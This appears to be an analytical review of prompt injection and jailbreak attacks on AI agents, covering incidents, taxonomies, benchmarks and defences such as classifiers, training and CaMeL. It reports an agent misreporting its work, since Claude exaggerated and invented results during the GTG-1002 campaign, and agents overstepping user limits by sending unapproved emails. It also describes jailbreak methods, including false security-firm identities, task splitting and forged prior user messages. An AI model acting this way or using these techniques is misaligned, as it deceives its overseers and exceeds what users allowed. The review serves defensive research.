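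Some incidents that caused serious harm are listed alongside prompt injection but don't clearly belong there. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises an OWASP round-up that includes two waves of self-spreading malware from May and June 2026. The first compromised more than 170 software packages and led to the theft of some credentials from OpenAI. The malware used configuration files for AI coding assistants, but it spread as code rather than by persuading one model to write to another. The other two incidents in the summary involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents during evaluations, with no outside attacker.

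### An espionage campaign that used Claude

The clearest case of harm involves a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

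Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators got around this in two ways. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The software kept track of the overall attack, so no instance had to be told the attack's purpose.

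This combines a false identity with the session splitting described in surveys of multi-turn jailbreaks. The group didn't need an optimised suffix or other strange text. A genuine security tester might send the same requests, so training a model to recognise jailbreaks would only partly help. The number and persistence of the requests eventually exposed the group, and Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation.

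According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. But Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

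Outside security researchers questioned parts of this account soon after it appeared. Some doubted that Claude had worked so independently. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other companies could use to look for the same group in their own records. These are fair objections. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work from the volume and timing of requests, without explaining what counts as a unit of work. It also could see only what happened on Claude. The objections matter less for understanding how the operators misled the model, because Anthropic could read what they wrote.

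Other campaigns of this kind followed. Malpedia, an index of malware research, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 further group labels, although a label doesn't show that the group used a jailbreak.

### How much can a thin record show?

Real attacks support some of the assumptions researchers make about attackers. Outsiders do write instructions for other people's agents, in places where anyone can edit or publish. GTG-1002 shows that a well-resourced user will spread a forbidden goal over many sessions. Attempts to break Freysa failed 481 times before one succeeded, which shows why a single attempt is a poor test. Researchers have also rehearsed attacks successfully, as when GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking a real vending-machine agent, and criminals could do the same with any public product. But none of these reports describes a criminal using a gradient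 search, a trained attacker model or a prompt that spreads between agents by itself.

This absence is weak evidence that such attacks aren't happening, partly because a successful theft may leave nothing for the victim to find. In a 2025 demonstration called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an outside address. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not appear in any log on the user's computer or the employer's network. OpenAI fixed the fault in early August 2025. There was no evidence of a campaign against the public, but in a case like this only the provider is well placed to detect one.

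The web searches start from familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, but the most successful attacks in recent experiments look like an ordinary part of the user's task. The searches are therefore more likely to find weak injections than effective ones. They also don't cover private emails and shared documents, and Google's archive leaves out most social media.

The lack of reports is more informative for some kinds of harm than for others. People tend to notice missing money or deleted files, so a large wave of such attacks would probably have come to light. Data theft could go unnoticed for much longer.

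Google also suggests that the numbers are low because injection hasn't been worth the effort. Until recently, even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. Google expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work. If Google's explanation is right, the low numbers so far reflect agents' limited abilities more than their resistance to attack.

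## How do taxonomies classify these attacks?

How an attack is classified depends on which taxonomy is used. Damianakis and Psounis collected 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for prompt injections and jailbreaks, with 1,488 categories between them. NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, OWASP by the risk to an application, and MITRE by the steps of an intrusion. Damianakis and Psounis's own taxonomy, PIATLAS, sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text.

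### Goals, risks and steps

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, covers attacks on all kinds of machine learning, including image classifiers. Damianakis and Psounis, whose search ran to September 2026, used the March 2025 edition. Of the four schemes, NIST's is the closest to a threat model. It classifies two attackers who both want private data differently if one can edit a page that the model reads and the other can only send queries. The wording of an attack affects its classification much less, and NIST has no category for text that imitates a trusted source.

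OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks for people who build and run these applications. The August 2026 edition kept the 2025 edition's ten categories but reordered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools or permissions than is safe. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists improper output handling last. That risk arises when other software uses the model's output without checking it.

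For this edition, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the experts' ranking and the incident data match most clearly on excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine describes the number of recorded prompt injection incidents as relatively low. Prompt injection therefore seems to rank first more because of expert judgement than because of recorded incidents, so the ranking doesn't show how often each kind of attack happens.

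The definition of prompt injection has also become very broad. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the injected input can be an image, an audio track, a stored memory or the model's own intermediate reasoning, and that it need not be human-readable. Since December 2025, OWASP has kept a separate list for agents, which includes risks such as goal hijacking.

MITRE's ATLAS separates tactics, an intruder's goals at a given point, from techniques, the ways of achieving them. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), defines 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, and Damianakis and Psounis cite a further release from August. ATLAS covers much the same ground as the kill chain for promptware, in more detail. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes prompt injection as a single technique with direct and indirect versions, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists a third, "triggered".

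ATLAS has two features that the other schemes lack. It labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised, which helps readers tell a laboratory result from something attackers have done. It also has a tactic for preparation, called AI attack staging, which includes training a stand-in for the target model. MITRE warns that defenders can do little about preparation that happens offline.

### How the text is built

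PIATLAS starts from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction in its input. The model reads the text, works out where it came from, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the request in context and chooses a form of reply. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and an attacker can change any of these parts without changing the request.

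Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about toasters, and the page's author wants the summary to recommend a brand of marmalade. The six classes give the author six ways to try:

- Instruction manipulation changes the command itself. The page lists the recommendation as the last step in writing a good summary.
- Structural spoofing changes the apparent source. The page puts the recommendation inside an imitation of a status message from the assistant's own browser.
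- Obfuscation changes how easy the text is to inspect. The author writes the recommendation in Morse code.
- Social engineering changes the reason to comply. The author pleads that the marmalade factory will close without new customers.
- Scenario framing changes the situation. The page asks the assistant to play a village grocer who sells nothing but marmalade.
- Output coercion changes the form of the reply. The page demands that the summary open with a sentence about breakfast spreads.

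The classes divide further into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each label applies to a piece of text, so one attack can have several labels. The differences between classes can be small. Claiming to be the boss is social engineering when done in ordinary prose, but structural spoofing when done with a fake system label. Arguing that the model shouldn't refuse is social engineering, while forbidding it to refuse is output coercion.

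Damianakis and Psounis call their choice of six classes a heuristic and say that merging social engineering with scenario framing would also make sense. About half of the 1,488 categories they collected matched at least one of the six classes. The rest concerned other matters, such as delivery, and none required a seventh class. Because they did the matching themselves, this is weaker support than an outsider's attempt to find a seventh class would be.

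In their AUTOPI paper, Damianakis and Psounis also cite studies of models' internals that support parts of this account. In one, certain components of a model shifted their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. In another, researchers found that models represent refusal separately from the judgement that a request is harmful, which helps explain how an attacker could suppress the refusal alone. These findings make it more plausible that the decisions are separate, but they don't show that a model makes exactly six.

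A further test gave mixed results. The pair used a program that represents texts as points in space, instructed it to focus on how each attack was built, and grouped nearby points without using the PIATLAS labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups agreed with the labels at 0.51. Grouping the attacks by their source benchmark scored 0.40, so the program detected more than each benchmark's style. But attacks from different benchmarks with identical techniques almost never landed in the same group (0.3% of pairs, against 15% for random pairs), so wording evidently still had a large effect.

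### What the benchmarks leave out

Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks according to the PIATLAS taxonomy. The first author checked a sample of 300 without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed closely on the classes. But he had helped design the taxonomy, so the check doesn't show whether other people would apply it the same way.

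Common agent benchmarks use only two to four of the six classes, if a class counts when it appears in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates. InjecAgent and ASB use two, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn use four. Those four include obfuscation, which appears in only three of AgentDojo's 36 templates and one of AgentDyn's 11. None of the benchmarks has a template that uses scenario framing, so a defence that scores well on them could still fail against an attacker who asks the agent to play a part.

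The gap is in the templates, though, not necessarily in the scenarios. When AUTOPI wrote its own attacks for AgentDojo's scenarios, it succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B with all six classes. Technique coverage is meant for this kind of comparison.

People attacking a live defence also chose different methods than benchmark designers did. In the public contest LLMail-Inject, participants attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several defences. The table compares a sample of 4,000 contest templates with the benchmark templates.

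| Class | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks underrepresent the attacks that adaptive attackers use. The numbers support that for this contest, but about 98% of the distinct submissions to this contest and a similar one failed. The table therefore shows what people try against a defence, which may differ from what works.

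### One attack under four schemes

EchoLeak, the attack in which an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak company data through an image address, belongs somewhere different in each scheme.

NIST's scheme classifies the Copilot email attack as an indirect prompt injection by an attacker who wants private information and controls something the model reads. The attack involves at least three of the risks on OWASP's list. The email is a prompt injection, the leak is sensitive information disclosure, and the app loading an address that Copilot wrote is improper output handling.

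ATLAS would divide the attack into steps. The attacker gains initial access when the email arrives and evades a defence when Microsoft's classifier lets the email through. Collection happens when Copilot retrieves the company's secrets, and exfiltration happens when the image request sends them outside the company.

Damianakis and Psounis classify the email as instruction manipulation and social engineering, because it addressed its human recipient, described the steps as routine and gave compliance as a reason for not mentioning the email. PIATLAS leaves out the image address, which made the theft possible without a click. Damianakis and Psounis likewise found that in many of the 13 public incidents they examined, the wording was fairly plain and the clever part was how the text or the stolen data travelled.

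Small changes to the attack would affect its classification differently in each scheme. If the email had told an agent to delete files, the attacker's goal in NIST's scheme would change, and the ATLAS classification would end with impact instead of exfiltration, but the PIATLAS classes could stay the same. If the attacker had written the instruction in Morse code, its PIATLAS classes would also include obfuscation, but the attacker's goal would stay the same.

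### What the schemes record poorly

If the attacker had revised the email five hundred times on a test account, ATLAS could record this as staging, but not the number of tries or what the attacker learned from them. The other three classifications would change only if the revisions also changed the wording or gave the attacker new access.

Iterative attacks differ from single prompts in feedback, turns, attempts and knowledge of the defence, and most taxonomies record these properties poorly. NIST's comes closest because it classifies attackers by their knowledge and access, which limit what they can learn. But an attacker with query access might send one query or a hundred thousand. OWASP's categories are about the application, so they record little about the attacker's persistence.

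PIATLAS deliberately omits these properties so that it classifies only the text. It labels each turn of a multi-turn attack separately, and it classifies Crescendo's gradual escalation as social engineering based on commitment. It labels a suffix that GCG found after 256,000 evaluations as obfuscation of the "non-semantic sequence" type, and would give the same label to a meaningless string that someone typed at random. This is a sensible way to study wording, but the labels don't show how much work the attacker had to do.

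Some specialised schemes fill part of the gap, such as one that sorts multi-turn jailbreaks by how the attacker arranges the goal across messages. Chu adds a time dimension to the classification of attacks on agents, with separate classes for attacks within one model call, within one session and across sessions. A fourth class covers attacks hidden in the model's weights or training data, and failures with no specific malicious input. This puts poisoned memory and an ordinary injection in different classes. But a hundred separate one-call attempts would fall into the same class as one attempt, because the scheme classifies attacks by how long they take to work, not by how often the attacker tries.

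The omissions make results hard to compare. In the sources they reviewed, Ulurmak and Kurban found no safety protocol that developers applied consistently across the leading models. They recommend that testers decide in advance how many attempts to allow.

### The attackers compared

The table below describes typical cases of the attackers covered so far, using the properties that the four schemes tend to omit.

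| Attacker | Channel | Knowledge | Feedback | Turns | Attempts | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | Chat box | What any user knows, plus prompts shared online | The reply | 1 | 1, after many unrecorded tries by others | Tests of shared prompts, mostly from 2022 and 2023 |
| Planted instruction | Web page, email, file or tool result | The type of application, but often not the user's request | Usually none | 1 | One text, which one or many assistants may read | Fixed templates on agent benchmarks, demonstrations on live products |
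| Automated search | Chat box or programming interface | Anything from text replies to full weights | A score or reply after each try | Usually 1 | About ten to hundreds of thousands | Success rates on standard harmful requests |
| Multi-turn conversation | Chat box | The conversation so far | Every reply | About 5 to 10 | A few, often with backtracking | Conversations scored by a model or a person |
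| Defence-aware attack | Any | How the defence works | Results from the defended system, sometimes a detector's scores | Usually 1 | Often hundreds | New attacks on published defences |
| Trained attacker | Mostly tool results and files | Often the user's request, plus experience with other models | Rewards in training, sometimes a rehearsal, perhaps nothing from the victim | Usually 1 | Many in training, then 1 to about 100 | Benchmark results, developers' own reports |
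| Multi-stage campaign | Several accounts, sessions or systems | Grows as the attack proceeds | The result of each stage | Many | Many | Providers' incident reports, researchers' demonstrations |

One attack can belong to several rows. EchoLeak was a planted instruction, and it was also a defence-aware attack because its creators found ways around particular filters. GPT-Red is a trained attacker that plants instructions and can rehearse them.

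The rows also aren't in chronological order. Defence-aware attacks are as old as the term "prompt injection", and older types of attacker remain active after newer ones appear. In 2026, a few fixed templates still accounted for most of the injections researchers found on public web pages.

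## Which defences hold against which attacker?

Developers can train a model to resist attacks, put classifiers around it, limit what the surrounding system lets it do, or watch how people use it over time. These defences are suited to different attackers. For example, training on known injections may stop a stranger who copies one of them, but not a stranger who spends a week trying out attacks on a test account.

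### Teaching a model whom to obey

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training models to follow the instruction with more authority when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the OpenAI team used synthetic conflicts to train GPT-3.5 on a three-level hierarchy, and no published recipe has since gone beyond three or four levels. An agent may read text from more than four sources, including a platform, a developer, a user, several tools and other agents.

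This training relies on an outsider's text reaching the model with the correct label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a model that has learned the hierarchy gives more weight to anything the surrounding software marks as privileged. The training therefore helps an attacker whose planted text is wrongly marked as privileged. Even correct labels don't fully solve the problem, since Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its label.

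### Training on attacks

Google DeepMind also trained Gemini 2.5 on prompt injections, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The attacker, as in Google's risk estimates, is an outsider who tests and refines one email or calendar event before the victim's assistant reads it.

Shi and colleagues made the training data in three steps:

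1. They generated varied conversations involving different tools and different kinds of private information.
2. Automated attackers wrote injections that worked, and another program adapted these into thousands more for new situations.
3. For each successful injection, they produced a safe reply by adding a warning to the prompt. They kept only replies that did the user's task and ignored the injection.

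The training worked well against an attacker who reuses old injections. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the training had not covered any of the five tools in this test. Shi and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only this test.

Three automated attackers then optimised new injections against Gemini 2.5 to steal a passport number. TAP rewrites text in ordinary language, actor-critic does the same guided by the target's probabilities, and beam search adds random tokens. The table gives the success rate of each attacker's best injection on conversations that were not used to optimise it.

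| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Across the six comparisons, the attack success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points, and Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Resistance to random tokens carried over completely to the calendar, while resistance to TAP hardly carried over. Gemini 2.5 is also the more capable model, and Shi and colleagues suspect that this made it easier to attack in ordinary language.

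In the calendar scenario, a short warning at the end of the prompt not to expose private information protected the model much more than the training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5, so the training added only a little protection. However, the warning also forbids sharing that a user may want. Shi and colleagues think it probably suits their simple test too well, because the attacker there needs only one extra tool call.

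### Why the gains may not carry over

Shi and colleagues trained and tested Gemini with the same attack methods, and they call any protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable". Damianakis and Psounis give a simple way to see the problem. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacker who uses only technique c. A test that covers some techniques finds the lowest R(c) among those, and

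lowest R(c) among tested techniques ≥ lowest R(c) among all techniques

Suppose a model withstands 95% of attacks that claim authority, 90% of those that imitate a system message and 40% of those written in French. The lowest rate in a test without French is 90%, and more training on the other two techniques will raise that figure without helping against attacks in French. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example, since it almost never fails against GPT-Red's direct injections but was less robust against an unfamiliar attacker on another benchmark.

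Training on some attacks can improve resistance to others. SecAlign, which trains models on two simple kinds of injection, at first appeared to resist stronger attacks outside its training data, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a jailbreak study in which training on more kinds of attack, with the same amount of data, improved resistance to unfamiliar ones.

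An attack can also contain nothing that looks like an injected command. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant whose user wanted only a summary. One of the emails claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B model sent an acknowledgement 54% of the time, and the version with SecAlign training did so 88% of the time.

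When the email only said that an automatic reply would be fine, the rates were almost the same, at 50% and 85%. So the false claim made little difference, and both models were too ready to reply. Sending an acknowledgement is fairly harmless, and neither model sent anything when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried 4,300 injections that people had written for a contest. The result suggests that SecAlign doesn't improve a model's judgement about what its user has allowed. It is weaker evidence that SecAlign makes theft easier. The training also made the model worse at reporting suspicious emails. When asked to do so, the trained model flagged only 55% of the contest injections, while the ordinary model flagged 90%.

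### Classifiers around the model

A classifier can block an exchange even when the model would answer. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop users who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions about such weapons.

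*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, which used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply without the prompt. Red teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The next version used 23% more compute and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

Later testing did find universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the redesign that followed. The new classifier reads a reply together with its prompt. To save money, a probe on the model's internal activations checks every exchange first and sends only about 5.5% to the larger classifier.

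The table compares four designs. Red teamers had eight forbidden questions, and a break counts as serious if a single strategy got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Red-team attempts | Serious breaks | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
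| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final design) | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving is the clearest improvement. The drop in refusals is smaller than the headline comparison of 0.05% with 0.38% suggests, because Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests. The final design refuses slightly more often than the two before it. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be lower than any of these figures.

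Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design. Their one serious break took 30 hours to find, and none of their strategies got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Four strategies had done so against the old design, after 27 hours on average. But one break is too few to rank the final design reliably. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This is firmer evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps, though the comparison is approximate because the questions and rewards changed between tests.

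Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table.

Getting past a classifier can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks of the kind that had beaten the old design. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The gap between the attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

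There is good evidence that these classifiers protect against a skilled, paid user who keeps trying through an ordinary account. They offer no protection if the attacker can download the model and run it without them. They also cover only a narrow range of subjects, such as weapons, so they would not catch an instruction hidden in an email that tells an assistant to forward an invoice.

Developers have separate classifiers for injections, but adaptive attackers had beaten several of them by 2025. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Meta's two Prompt Guard detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that someone had authorised the assistant to act. They measured the probability that a detector would score a random email with such a claim above a random neutral one. The results were 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5.

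The test is a little unfair to the detectors, which look for injected commands and see only the email. They can't check whether a claim of permission is false, because that depends on what the user has said.

### Rules that assume the model will fail

A developer who assumes that an attacker will eventually fool the model can also limit what happens next. In June 2025, Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls the content can get an agent with all three to send the data out. Removing any one of them prevents this theft, however good the attacker's text is. In EchoLeak, Copilot had all three, because it could read company files and a stranger's email, and the user's app would load an outside address.

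Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties unless a person supervises it:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Such rules don't depend on how many times the attacker tries or whether they have trained a model. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. If it reads strangers' messages and can change things, an attacker might get it to delete a public web page. Counting properties by session can also miss attacks that use an agent's long-term memory. An agent could save a poisoned note while reading the web in one session and obey it in the next, when it has access to private files.

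The bigger difficulty is that an email assistant needs all three properties to be useful. Meta's rule would therefore require a person to supervise it, and people who approve dozens of actions a day may begin to approve them without reading them.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), allows an agent all three properties but controls how information moves between them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes the design as a planner that never sees tool outputs and a quarantined model that reads them but makes no decisions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the caterer's address in Priya's latest email and send the guest list there.

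1. The planner reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, extracts the address, opens the guest list and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type, in this case an email address.
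4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
5. Before any tool call with consequences, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy might say that guest lists can go only to addresses the user has approved. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter stops it or asks the user.

If Priya's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, nothing happens, however persuasive the instruction is, because the program has no step for bank statements and the planner never reads the email. Damianakis and Psounis therefore say that rewriting the injection can't test a system like CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL adds rules around the model without changing it, so a developer can also use it with a closed model.

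The guarantee covers the order of the steps and whatever the policy forbids, but not whether the values are true. An attacker who can write Priya's email can put in a false address for the caterer, and the program will send the guest list there unless the policy prevents it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this a data-flow attack, as opposed to a control-flow attack, which gives the agent a different task. CaMeL also can't stop a false email from producing a false summary, and it isn't meant to stop a jailbreak by the user.

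The guarantee also depends on policies that someone has to write, and a loose policy lets more attacks through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the use of Python, because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove where information can flow.

In their own tests of CaMeL, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report a moderate loss of usefulness, with agents completing 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The loss would probably be larger for open-ended requests, such as asking an assistant to do whatever a landlord's email says, because the planner can't write the steps without reading the email.

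### Old injections against three system defences

Other system defences give the agent more freedom. Progent controls the agent's privileges, DRIFT combines dynamic rules with isolation of injected text, and the defence in *ROPE* (2026) enforces policies according to where text came from. Damianakis and Psounis tested all three with injections that AUTOPI had already used successfully against Qwen3.6-35B. For each defence, they replayed one injection per scenario, once and unchanged, against the same model.

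| Defence | Injections that worked again, out of 351 scenarios |
|---|---|
| DRIFT | 2.6% |
| Progent | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 8.3% |

These three defences stopped more than 90% of injections that had all worked on the undefended model. The test was static, so Damianakis and Psounis call the attack success rates a lower bound on what AUTOPI could achieve if it adapted. AutoDojo, which rewrites its injections against the target, provides some adaptive evidence, and it also succeeded less than 10% of the time against each defence.

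The defences also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. A company might accept that for an agent that makes payments, but few people would keep a personal assistant that failed at so many extra tasks.

### Watching accounts instead of messages

Filters and system rules usually judge one exchange or action at a time. A provider can also look for patterns across conversations and accounts, which makes repeated attempts risky for the attacker. This monitoring helps more when the attacker's failed attempts happen where the provider can see them.

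| Attacker | Where the failed attempts happen | Who could notice them |
|---|---|---|
| User who keeps rewording a jailbreak | One account | The provider |
| User who splits a goal among sessions | Several conversations, each harmless in itself | The provider, if it connects them |
| Stranger who rehearses on a test account | The stranger's own account with the same product | The provider, but not the victim's employer |
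| Stranger who practises on a downloaded model | The stranger's own hardware | Nobody |
| Sender of the same email to thousands of people | The recipients' inboxes | The email or assistant provider |

Monitoring may detect an attacker only after some attacks have succeeded. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage group by its pattern of use, but the group had already broken into a handful of organisations.

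Attackers are also rare, so a monitor needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts belong to attackers, and a monitor flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. The provider can investigate the flagged accounts, but it can't reasonably ban them all automatically.

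An injection can manipulate a monitor that is itself a language model, as happened with the first detectors in 2022. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* builds a monitor with CaMeL's division of roles, in which one part reads the untrusted text and another gives the verdict. The paper leaves this monitor out of its main comparison, so how much the division helps is still an open question.

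### Will prompt injection ever go away?

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It advised developers to reduce the risk and limit the damage. That month, OpenAI wrote in a post about its Atlas browser that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Shi and colleagues report an academic consensus that training alone can't fully solve the wider problem of inputs designed to mislead a model.

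Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't be enough. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is data, not an instruction, but whether the agent should pay depends on whether it is true.

Their argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker has made it up. The agent has the same evidence in both, so it must pay with the same probability, a, in both. It wrongly refuses a genuine request with probability 1 − a and wrongly pays an attacker with probability a. The two error rates therefore always add up to one:

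(1 − a) + a = 1

A stricter agent makes fewer payments to attackers but refuses more genuine requests. Avoiding this trade-off requires more evidence, such as a digital signature, a company record or an answer from the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show there will always be a genuine request and an attack that look identical to the agent. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because each method of checking covers only some of the claims an attacker could make.

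An iterative attack also targeted the email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. An attacker model received the assistant's system prompt and made three runs of up to 15 rounds at each of 150 scenarios, with a judge explaining what had worked. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, so the attacker's approach contributed more to its success than repeated tries did. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

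The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user. This shows how badly agents can judge such claims, but it isn't a good example of the impossible case, because software with access to the user's sent mail could check whether the message exists.

Clear limits from the user help as well. In another test, with no attacker, a colleague sent a message requesting both a task the user had authorised and an email to an outsider that the user hadn't approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the email in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

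Optimists point to the low attack success rates that developers now report after training, and to the guarantees of designs like CaMeL. Both are consistent with the pessimists' view. A success rate of 2% after 15 attempts is a large improvement, but some attacks still succeed, and the figure covers only the attacks tested. CaMeL can rule out some actions completely, but only by ignoring instructions in outside text even when they are legitimate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to isolation because it would also block the refund that the head of department really had approved.

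The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much freedom an agent should have. Nobody has shown how to build an agent that can act on anything it reads without ever acting for an attacker. When an agent has a narrow job, such as paying invoices from a fixed list of suppliers, a developer can already block payments to anyone else, although the agent could still pay a false invoice from a listed supplier.
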